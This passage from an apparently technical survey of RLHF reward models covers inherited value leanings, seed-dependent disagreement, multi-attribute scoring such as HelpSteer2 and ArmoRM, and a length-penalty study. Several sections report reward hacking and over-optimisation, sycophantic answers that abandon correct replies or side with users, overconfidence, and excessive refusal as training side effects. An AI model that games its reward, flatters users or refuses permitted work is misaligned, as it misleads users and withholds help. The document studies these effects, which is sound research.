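When the prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the prompt asked for something bad, both differences reversed. A reward model that scored communion words higher in any context would have ranked them higher under both kinds of prompt.

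The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and researchers conventionally call values around 0.5 medium. If the ranks were normally distributed, a d of 0.4 would mean that a randomly chosen rank from the favoured group is better than one from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

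Llama-based models lean towards freedom only relative to Gemma-based models. The ten highest-scoring tokens of a Llama-based model still included more communion tokens than agency tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models had 5 communion tokens in the top ten and no agency tokens.

A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. With positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. With negative prompts, only the difference for care reversed as expected. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference had the same direction whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than a difference in values.

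### The same split before any reward training

Developers built these reward models from language models that Google and Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, so the lean toward agency or communion could have come from that tuning. To check, Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions showed the same split as the reward models.

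They also compared the language models over the whole vocabulary. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum can be inverted to recover the reward from a model before and after training. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for an answer gives the reward that would turn one into the other, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. The algebra holds even if the second model was not trained from the first, so the same method can estimate what reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

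The highest log ratios mostly belong to tokens that neither model will ever produce. For example, a token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a hundred million under Llama has a log ratio of 9.2. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces this token's score to about 0.00000005. A token with a probability of 10% under one model and 60% under the other scores 0.63. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten.

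For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 shared tokens in the shift from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" scored second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally widened with model size. This is good evidence that the difference is between the model families and not specific to two small models, although it all comes from one question.

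### Training two reward models on the same comparisons

The ten public reward models differ in too many ways to show that the base model causes the lean. So the researchers trained their own from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, keeping the data and training settings the same for both. They used two datasets: a Skywork collection of about 77,000 comparisons, and subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, which has about 850,000. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on it.

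In the Skywork runs, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over the first four saved copies, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

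The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. In these experiments, the two models converged only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Some widely used datasets are larger than that, including the Anthropic pairs in the *SEAL* audit, so a developer using one might expect the problem to go away.

Two further results make that doubtful. The researchers repeated the training with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, and its lean towards communion was even stronger than Gemma's. The gap between the Qwen-based model and the others did not narrow during the Skywork run, even after about 100,000 comparisons. The researchers also found a large gap between two reward models, one from Gemma and one from Llama, that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group used a different method, which keeps the language model's original last layer and penalises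 changes that would damage its ability to generate text. This may preserve the base model's leanings as a side effect, so the pair doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would fail to close the gap under ordinary training.

The in-house runs also used low-rank adaptation, a common way to save compute that trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network frozen. This could make inherited leanings last longer than they would if training could change every parameter, but the paper does not test full training. When the gap between two reward models closes, they agree with each other but may still disagree with the people who made the comparisons.

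Christian and colleagues note that one-word answers restrict the questions one can ask, although the 2025 paper found similar patterns in longer answers, which it built with a search technique from jailbreak research. They also note that their controlled experiments used small models and tracked only agency and communion, and that overcoming inherited leanings on many values at once might take far more data. They did not train a policy on any of these reward models, so it is an inference that a higher score for "love" would lead to an assistant that talks differently about how to live.

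### Reward models that differ only in a random seed

Gemma and Llama differ in their training text, architecture and vocabulary. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from Google, shows that reward models can diverge because of much smaller differences. The researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of text that the model sees. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

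The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones agreed with the human choice an average of 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then sampled several summaries of each post from a policy and selected the one that each reward model scored highest.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pick by chance | Same pick, different pretraining seeds | Same pick, same pretraining seed |
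|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| 16 | 6% | 40% | 57% |
| 64 | 2% | 26% | 43% |

When picking the best of 16 summaries, two reward models with different pretraining seeds usually chose different ones, even though they had learned from the same comparisons and scored equally well on the test. Sharing a pretraining seed raised agreement considerably. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average reward rose by 2.2 points on its own scores. The gain was about 89% as large when measured by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and about 76% as large when measured by those with a different seed. The part of the gain that the other models' scores don't reproduce is, in effect, the selecting model's own error.

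Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, most of all under a weak KL penalty. Developers use reward models in this setting, where the policy moves away from the answers that people compared and toward answers whose scores depend more on the reward model's pretraining.

One remedy is to combine several reward models in the hope that their errors cancel. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so scores from different models may not be comparable. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. When a single reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model used as the judge rated that summary above an ordinary one from the same policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with the same pretraining seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to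 90%. Under reinforcement learning, too, the groups with different pretraining seeds did best and were the least prone to over-optimisation.

Groups of reward models did not help when all their members made the same mistake. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, whether it trained on the average of the five reward models or on any of the three that were tested individually. The comparisons gave no visible reason to favour lists, so the models must all have extrapolated towards them from something else. In the same way, training for good summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The researchers did not establish where the shared errors come from. Possible sources are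 the comparisons and a common habit from pretraining, in which all five models learned from samples of one web corpus.

The study didn't combine reward models from different families. Averaging a Gemma-based model with a Llama-based one might offset their opposite leanings on agency and communion, but it wouldn't remove a leaning they share.

### When a policy's values settle

A policy also starts from a base model and inherits its leanings. Several studies have tried to find the stage of training at which a policy's values become fixed.

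Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a psychological model of politeness to estimate how much weight a language model gives to being informative, to being kind, and to how it comes across. In the test, someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and the language model chooses what to tell the baker from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The estimates come from many such choices. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets with two methods, PPO and DPO, for eight combinations in all, and measured the weights throughout training.

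The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. The datasets had the expected effects. Anthropic's data, for instance, raised the weight on kindness. But the starting model affected most of the weights more than the dataset or the method did, and the Qwen and Llama profiles did not converge. Since the starting models were already instruction-tuned, the difference between them includes the effects of Alibaba's and Meta's post-training.

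*Value Drifts* points instead to supervised fine-tuning, which sets stances that mostly survive preference training. In WildChat, a fine-tuning dataset of real conversations with an OpenAI model, 72% of the relevant examples take a neutral stance on contested topics. Training a small Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase coming in the first 9% of training. Training the same model instead on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67% of the relevant examples are supportive, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and did not make neutral answers more likely.

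The two studies are consistent if a model keeps its base model's leanings on a question until some stage of training provides clear evidence on it. WildChat and Alpaca had a definite slant on immigration, while neither of Murthy's preference datasets was about what to tell someone who has baked a bad cake.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research update, gives similar evidence from much larger models. The company's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two sets scored much alike on tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The team warns against extending this result to other model families, and the comparison can't separate the effects of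 pretraining from those of supervised fine-tuning. A follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing the offending examples from the fine-tuning data often has surprisingly little effect, as one would expect if some of the traits have another source.

### Two ways in for the same prior

At the KL-penalised optimum, an answer's probability depends on its probability under the reference policy and on its reward. Pretraining shapes the reference policy directly, and it shapes the reward through the reward model's base model. Christian and colleagues point out that work on the bias preserved by the KL penalty therefore addresses only the first of these two influences.

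The weaker the penalty, the more the policy's preferences depend on the reward model's base model rather than its own. Suppose the reference policy is three times as likely to recommend a choice for the sake of family as for the sake of independence, and the reward model, because of its base, scores the family answer 0.2 points higher. (These figures are illustrative, since the paper reports ranks and not gaps in points.) At a penalty strength of β = 0.5, the odds in favour of family rise from 3 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. With a reward model that favours independence by the same amount, they fall to 2 to 1, so the policy still favours family in both cases. At β = 0.05, the first reward model gives odds of 164 to 1 for family, and the second gives 18 to 1 for independence.

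*Value Drifts* demonstrates the first route. A large Qwen model wrote 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides on contested topics, so the comparisons carried a strong signal about stance. PPO, which includes the KL penalty, still hardly moved a small Llama model's stance on immigration, whichever side the data favoured. Lowering β, the penalty's weight, allowed larger shifts. DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 53 percentage points when the data favoured support, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when the data favoured that stance, which the model had rarely expressed before training.

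There is less evidence that the values a reward model takes from its base model reach the policy it trains. Murthy's PPO runs trained every policy on scores from the same public reward model, ArmoRM, which was built from Llama 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, how much the speaker wants to appear informative rather than kind ended up near 0.7 for both Qwen and Llama policies. With DPO, which has no separate reward model, the Qwen policies went almost to 1 and the Llama policies stayed lower. A shared reward model could make different policies more alike in this way, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of ArmoRM's Llama base from the effect of the comparisons it was trained on.

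## Scoring five attributes separately: HelpSteer2

The audits described so far start from a finished score and work back to the traits that move it. Another approach is to have people rate several traits separately and train the reward model to predict each rating. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA did this with a public dataset of 10,681 prompts, each with two answers. Reinforcement learning still needs one reward per answer, so somebody has to choose weights that combine the ratings into a single number.

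### How people rated the answers

More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed prompts that were not in English or that contained code, because they doubted their annotators could judge the answers. Most of the answers came from NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States then rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

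| Attribute | What a rating of 4 means | Agreement between annotators | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Does exactly what the prompt asked for | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Correctness | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Clear and consistent throughout | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | Uses the language of an expert | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
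| Verbosity | Long and detailed for what the prompt asked | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The agreement figure is a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement was much lower at first, at 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified the guidelines, had at least three people rate each answer, and kept the three annotations that agreed most. They also dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators still disagreed by more than two points on helpfulness. In all, they discarded about half of the annotations. This gives the reward model cleaner data, but it also removes the answers on which people's tastes differ.

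The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in the original HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. The drop matters because, under the covariance rule, a reward for helpfulness should lengthen answers only if longer answers tend to be rated more helpful.

### Five predictions and three sets of weights

The reward model is Llama 3 70B with a new last layer that outputs five numbers. Training minimises the squared difference between these numbers and the annotators' ratings, without using comparisons between answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that this helps the model distinguish verbosity from quality. A model trained only on which answer won may learn to score longer answers higher, since they win more often, whereas this one has to predict length separately.

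HelpSteer2 also points out that a score of 4 means the same thing for every prompt, while Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. A consistent scale is useful for filtering a dataset, but it should matter less for reinforcement learning, where a constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt cancels out.

NVIDIA published three sets of weights for combining the five attribute scores into one. The model cards for *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* and *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* list two of them, for people who want a single score from the reward model. The researchers used the third set to train policies.

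| Use | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, 70B model | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| Scoring, 340B model | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Training a policy, 70B model | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers chose these weights by searching for the values that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, not by judging how much a user should value correctness over brevity. They reported accuracy on the same benchmark, 88.8% for the smaller model and 92.0% for the larger, so both figures are probably a little too high.

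An attribute's weight is also a poor measure of its influence, because some ratings vary more than others. With the 70B scoring weights, an increase of one standard deviation in correctness adds 1.02 points to the score, and the same increase in helpfulness adds 0.83. For complexity and coherence it adds only 0.38 and 0.29, and for verbosity it subtracts only 0.30. Nearly all the answers were coherent (the average rating was 3.64 out of 4), so coherence seldom separates two answers.

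### Two answers that swap places

The annotation guidelines include a pair of rated answers that shows what the verbosity weight does. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One answer is "No". The other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." The guidelines rate the first 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 and the second 3, 4, 4, 1, 2, in the order of the table. With the 70B scoring weights, the scores are:

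"No": 0.65·4 + 0.8·4 + 0.45·4 + 0.55·0 − 0.4·0 = 7.6

Full sentence: 0.65·3 + 0.8·4 + 0.45·4 + 0.55·1 − 0.4·2 = 6.7

If the verbosity weight is +0.4 instead of −0.4, the first answer still scores 7.6, but the second scores 8.3 and ranks first. The ranking flips at a weight of +0.05, so in this case a developer who valued extra detail only a little would still prefer the full sentence.

Training a policy on these scores at β = 0.5 would multiply the odds of "No" over the full sentence by about 6 with the original weights, and divide them by about 4 with the reversed sign. With a single-score reward model, the developer would have to collect new comparisons or build a correction to get the same change.

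### Training with the weighted score

Wang, Dong and colleagues trained policies in several ways, starting from one supervised model based on Llama 3 70B. They first ran DPO on the dataset, treating the answer with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner. For a second round of DPO, the model wrote ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the answers with the highest and lowest weighted scores became the winner and loser. They also ran PPO with the weighted score as the reward.

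The other method, SteerLM 2.0, trains the policy to write answers that match a requested set of ratings, instead of weighting the attributes. The researchers requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Unlike a weight, which can only push an attribute up or down, a target can be set to a middle value, which is what most people want for length.

| Policy | MT-Bench, 1–10 | TruthfulQA | Arena Hard | Mean length in characters |
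|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 39.6 | 1,514 |
| DPO on helpfulness ratings | 8.04 | 0.632 | 41.8 | 1,532 |
| Second round of DPO, on weighted scores | 8.09 | 0.633 | 42.5 | 1,492 |
| PPO on weighted scores | 8.13 | 0.563 | 39.9 | 1,497 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 39.1 | 1,472 |

MT-Bench and Arena Hard are sets of questions whose answers are judged by a GPT-4 model. TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model gives to true answers in multiple-choice questions. The gains are modest, and the Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of more than two points either way.

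Response length hardly changed when PPO trained the model on the weighted score, although the weights did not penalise verbosity. This fits the near-zero correlation between verbosity and helpfulness, but it is a weak test because PPO ran for only 64 steps.

The TruthfulQA score fell from 0.603 to 0.563 under PPO, even though correctness had the largest weight. Wang, Dong and colleagues suspect that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, so the policy's answers to such questions drifted. If they are right, the large weight preserved correctness only on the kinds of questions in the training prompts.

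### What the five scores leave out

The same guidelines asked annotators for a sixth rating, on whether the answer was safe, but the reward model has no output for it. The 70B model still ranked the right answer higher in 92.8% of RewardBench's safety comparisons, which the researchers attribute to an association between helpful and safe answers. The total score therefore responds to safety to some extent, but only through the other attributes, and a developer has no safety weight to adjust. Flattery has no separate score either. It will raise the reward if annotators tended to rate flattering answers as more helpful, and the five scores would not show that flattery was the cause.

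The five scores also carry overlapping information. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so one rating predicts the other with a typical error of about 0.4 points. If a developer moved the 70B model's entire helpfulness weight of 0.65 to correctness, the combined contribution of the two would have a correlation of 0.99 with the original. This may be why the searches could arrive at such different helpfulness weights for the two models. A separate score adds the most for verbosity, because helpfulness barely predicts it.

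A weighted sum also lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. With the 70B scoring weights, raising complexity from 0 to 4 adds 2.2 points, more than the 1.6 points lost when correctness falls from 4 to 2. A policy trained on that score could raise it by sounding like an expert. The training weights prevent this particular trade-off by setting the weight on complexity to zero.

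### Letting the prompt choose the weights

Using the same weights for every prompt is crude, since safety matters a great deal for a question about poisons and very little for one about fractions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, made the weights depend on the prompt. Their model, ArmoRM, scored the policies in Murthy's PPO runs. They froze an existing Bradley-Terry reward model built from Llama 3 8B and trained a new last layer to predict 19 ratings from eight datasets. They then trained a small network on ten datasets of comparisons to read the prompt and output 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1.

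Most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, and weights that cannot be negative cannot cancel that. So the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted rating = rating − λ · verbosity

They chose each λ so that the adjusted rating had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correction holds for answers like those in that dataset, but it is not guaranteed to hold once the policy's answers have moved away from them.

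ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 89.3 for NVIDIA's 340B model. ArmoRM differs from the Bradley-Terry model in both design and training data, so part of its gain may come from the additional rating data.

ArmoRM makes the trade-off easier to see because anyone can read the weights for a given prompt, though no person chose them. The weights depend only on the prompt, so a policy cannot shift them in its favour by rewording its answer.

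Replacing one reward model with another can also change how strongly training affects every trait at once. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, compared ArmoRM with a single-score Skywork model. The average score gap between paired answers was 4 to 10 points for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, depending on the trait tested. At β = 0.5, a lead of 4 points multiplies an answer's odds by about 3,000, and a lead of 0.1 multiplies them by 1.2. Developers therefore have to rescale the reward or change β. For PPO, HelpSteer2 divided the weighted score by its standard deviation.

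### Keeping the rewards apart until the model is in use

In the methods above, the weights are fixed before the policy is trained, so changing the balance requires another training run. Several newer methods let the developer choose the weights after training. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents one called MAHALO, which gives a single language model a separate last layer, or head, for each objective. Each head is trained by DPO on comparisons about its own objective, and this training also updates the rest of the network, which all the heads share. When the model is in use, the developer picks a weight for each head, and the model multiplies each head's raw outputs by its weight and adds them up before choosing the next token.

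In the ideal case, this gives the same policy as choosing the weights in advance. Suppose that head i has reached the optimum for its own reward, π₀ · exp(Rᵢ/β) / Zᵢ. Adding weighted raw outputs amounts to multiplying the heads' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the product over whole answers is proportional to

π₀ · exp((w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …)/β)

which is the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards. Real models mix the heads one token at a time, so the match is only approximate. The formula also makes clear that a trait missing from every Rᵢ is as uncovered as it would be under a single reward.

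Shen and colleagues tested MAHALO on mathematics, on human values such as helpfulness, and on tutoring conversations. They report that changing the head weights moved behaviour smoothly towards the chosen objective and left the other measures fairly stable. This stability is encouraging because updates for one head also change the network that all the heads share. They also used reward models that score each step of an answer to choose the next step during generation. This search helped most where a program can check the result, as in mathematics. Training helped more than search on subjective objectives.

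UniARM, from Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, does not train the policy at all. The policy stays frozen, and a small reward model, itself a language model, adjusts the probability of each next token:

new probability ∝ policy's probability × (reward model's probability)^(1/β)

The user supplies a weight for each objective, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and these weights rescale and shift the reward model's internal activations. Earlier methods needed a separate reward model, or at least a separate set of parameters, for each objective.

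Xie and colleagues report that UniARM beat PARM, the previous best method, on a safety task. Hypervolume, which measures how good a range of trade-offs a method can reach, was 18.5% higher, and mean inner product, which measures how well the results follow the requested weights, was 30.2% higher. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 65-billion-parameter policy on the same task, the gains were smaller, at 9.1% and 6.8%. The preference labels came from existing open reward models, so UniARM can reproduce those models' errors.

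### One score or several

NVIDIA's researchers later made a case for the single score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare the two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt and say whether one was better, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. An overall comparison can therefore pick up differences that the rating scale misses, including traits that nobody thought to list.

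HelpSteer2 also compares a reward model trained on all five attributes with one trained on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored higher on RewardBench (93.0 against 92.4), but the five-attribute model was better at telling good answers from excellent ones (85.5 against 84.2). The paper adds that a single output is easier to train and use. Combining helpfulness ratings with direct comparisons gave a RewardBench score of 94.1.

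A single score also leaves fewer settings to tune. A developer with five weights can keep adjusting them until a benchmark improves, and the HelpSteer2 weights came from such a search. A person's overall judgement of two complete answers leaves less room for this, but it doesn't show how the person weighed the attributes against each other.

The argument for several scores is that developers can see this trade-off and change it without collecting new data. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reuses the HelpSteer2 ratings this way to define many targets and test whether a model can be steered towards each. Separate ratings also preserve information that is lost when a developer reduces each pair to a winner and a loser. Wang, Xiong and colleagues note that a pair rated 1 and 5 then becomes the same training example as a pair rated 2 and 3. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song,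 2026) links such coarse, single-number supervision to a higher risk of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without the quality that the reward should measure.

RewardBench cannot settle the dispute, because it tests only whether a model ranks the better answer first, not whether a developer can control a particular trait. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also call it saturated in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with the best models scoring above 95%. On the evidence so far, a separate score is useful for a trait like verbosity, which varies independently of quality and may be wanted at different levels by different developers, but scoring helpfulness and correctness separately adds very little.

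### Where multi-attribute reward models stand in late 2026

NVIDIA has largely moved back to one score. Its *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, built with the combined method, outputs a single number, and the company has deprecated *nemotron-4-340b-reward*, the hosted version of the larger five-attribute model. For HelpSteer3-Preference, more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared about 40,000 pairs of responses, giving one overall preference per pair and a short written reason. The best reward model trained on this data reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark on which the previous best was 70.1%.

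The HelpSteer3 guidelines also show how a single score can come to cover new traits. They instructed annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language when prompts were in other languages, and to consider whether code had enough comments. Both traits can now affect the reward, but developers have no separate weight for adjusting either one.

Work on using several rewards continues mainly in research. MAHALO and UniARM, for example, aim to let users choose the balance between rewards. People still study ArmoRM and use it as a ready-made scorer. Separate scoring has also moved from fixed attributes to rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt and are covered in a later section. Rubrics are longer and more specific than the five HelpSteer2 attributes, but someone still has to decide how much each item counts.

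## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A single-score reward model has no verbosity weight to adjust, so developers who want shorter answers often subtract a length penalty from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with such a penalty. Its answers became shorter, but it also got more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. The researchers call it bias substitution when correcting the reward for one unwanted trait shifts training pressure onto another.

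### Length bias and the usual repair

Length bias is the tendency of reward models to score longer answers higher, whether or not the extra words help. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons scored 4,000 answers, and the scores rose strongly with length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), ten commonly used reward models scored GPT-4's detailed answers above its ordinary ones, and those above its concise ones.

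The bias probably starts in the comparisons, where the preferred answer is generally the longer one, and reinforcement learning then strengthens it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found in three settings that most of the reward gained during training came from longer answers. Training with a reward for length alone still reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised model, which suggests that the usual measures of improvement favour length too.

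*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. Lamparth and colleagues cite Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), who examined two fixes that weaken the link between length and reward. Both made the reward model worse at predicting human choices and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

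The simplest repair is a fixed charge per token:

adjusted reward = R(x,y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

λ is the number of reward points subtracted per 100 tokens. This penalty is common enough that *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it as the baseline for judging a newer method.

### Twelve training runs

Lamparth and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They trained it with GRPO on prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset, using scores from an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The policy wrote four answers of at most 256 tokens to each prompt. Every run lasted 600 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.02 and trained only a small set of added parameters. The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value with different random seeds, 12 in total. At λ = 8,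 an extra 50 tokens lowered an answer's score by 4 points.

They then tested each policy on questions it had not trained on, from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that need free-form answers. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the answers. To test for sycophancy, the researchers questioned the model's answers and counted how often it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

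| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Power of confidence to separate right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
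| Correct answers dropped when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The fifth row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured within bands of similar confidence.

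With the strongest length penalty, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty, and MMLU accuracy held steady. TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by 4 points. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from 24 points to 43, mainly because the model gave more wrong answers without lowering its stated confidence.

The runs with λ = 0 used the same reward model and the same number of steps, and they left accuracy, confidence and calibration about where they were before training, so the length penalty must have caused the damage. It must also have done more than outweigh the reward model's other preferences, which it could do because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Losing those preferences should at worst have left accuracy at its starting level of 0.56, but accuracy fell to 0.41.

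The size of the drop in accuracy is much less certain than its direction. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is wide (0.29 to 0.52) because the four seeds gave quite different results. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were of borderline statistical significance. The experiment also used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

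### Why a charge for length discourages hedging

A model that is unsure tends to add qualifications and alternatives, which make its answers longer than those of a model that sounds certain. A length penalty therefore lowers the reward for cautious answers more than for confident ones.

Suppose a cautious answer is 30 tokens longer than a confident one, and the reward model scores the cautious answer 1.4 points higher because people prefer it 80% of the time. At λ = 8, the length penalty subtracts 2.4 points for the extra tokens. The confident answer then scores 1 point higher overall, so training makes it more common.

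The reward model may favour the confident answer even before the length penalty is applied, in which case the penalty would add to an existing preference. Lamparth and colleagues cite Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models give an otherwise identical answer a higher score when it ends with a higher confidence figure. They also cite an audit of the same Skywork reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026). The audit did not test stated confidence, but it found that, among rewrites of equal length, the reward model favoured invented supporting details, which a strong language model acting as judge marked down.

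This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. A TriviaQA answer with a probability attached is already short, so the length penalty has little hedging to remove, and no TriviaQA question appeared in training. Training probably lowered accuracy on those questions by changing parameters that all prompts share. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence in the trained policy's answers, or measure whether the policies refused more often.

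A length penalty does not always make a model overconfident. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model and PPO. With the penalty, win rate still declined late in training, but the remaining problem was excessive refusal, which is closer to the opposite of overconfidence. They identified this problem by reading examples, and did not compare refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty.

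Flattery may also be linked to the length of answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict, it was not reliably associated with the length of the open-ended answer. A length penalty could therefore favour answers that take the user's side, although the GRPO runs showed no clear trend in how often models abandoned their answers when questioned. The original model already did so 72% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

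### Subtracting a trait from the reward

A length penalty with a fixed rate is one of several ways to correct a reward. Other methods estimate how much a reward model depends on a trait and subtract that amount, as ArmoRM does for verbosity.

Suppose researchers have measured K traits of each answer and written them as a column of numbers, Φ. The linear reliance of the reward model on these traits is the list of coefficients in the best linear approximation to its scores:

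g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ · E[ΦR]

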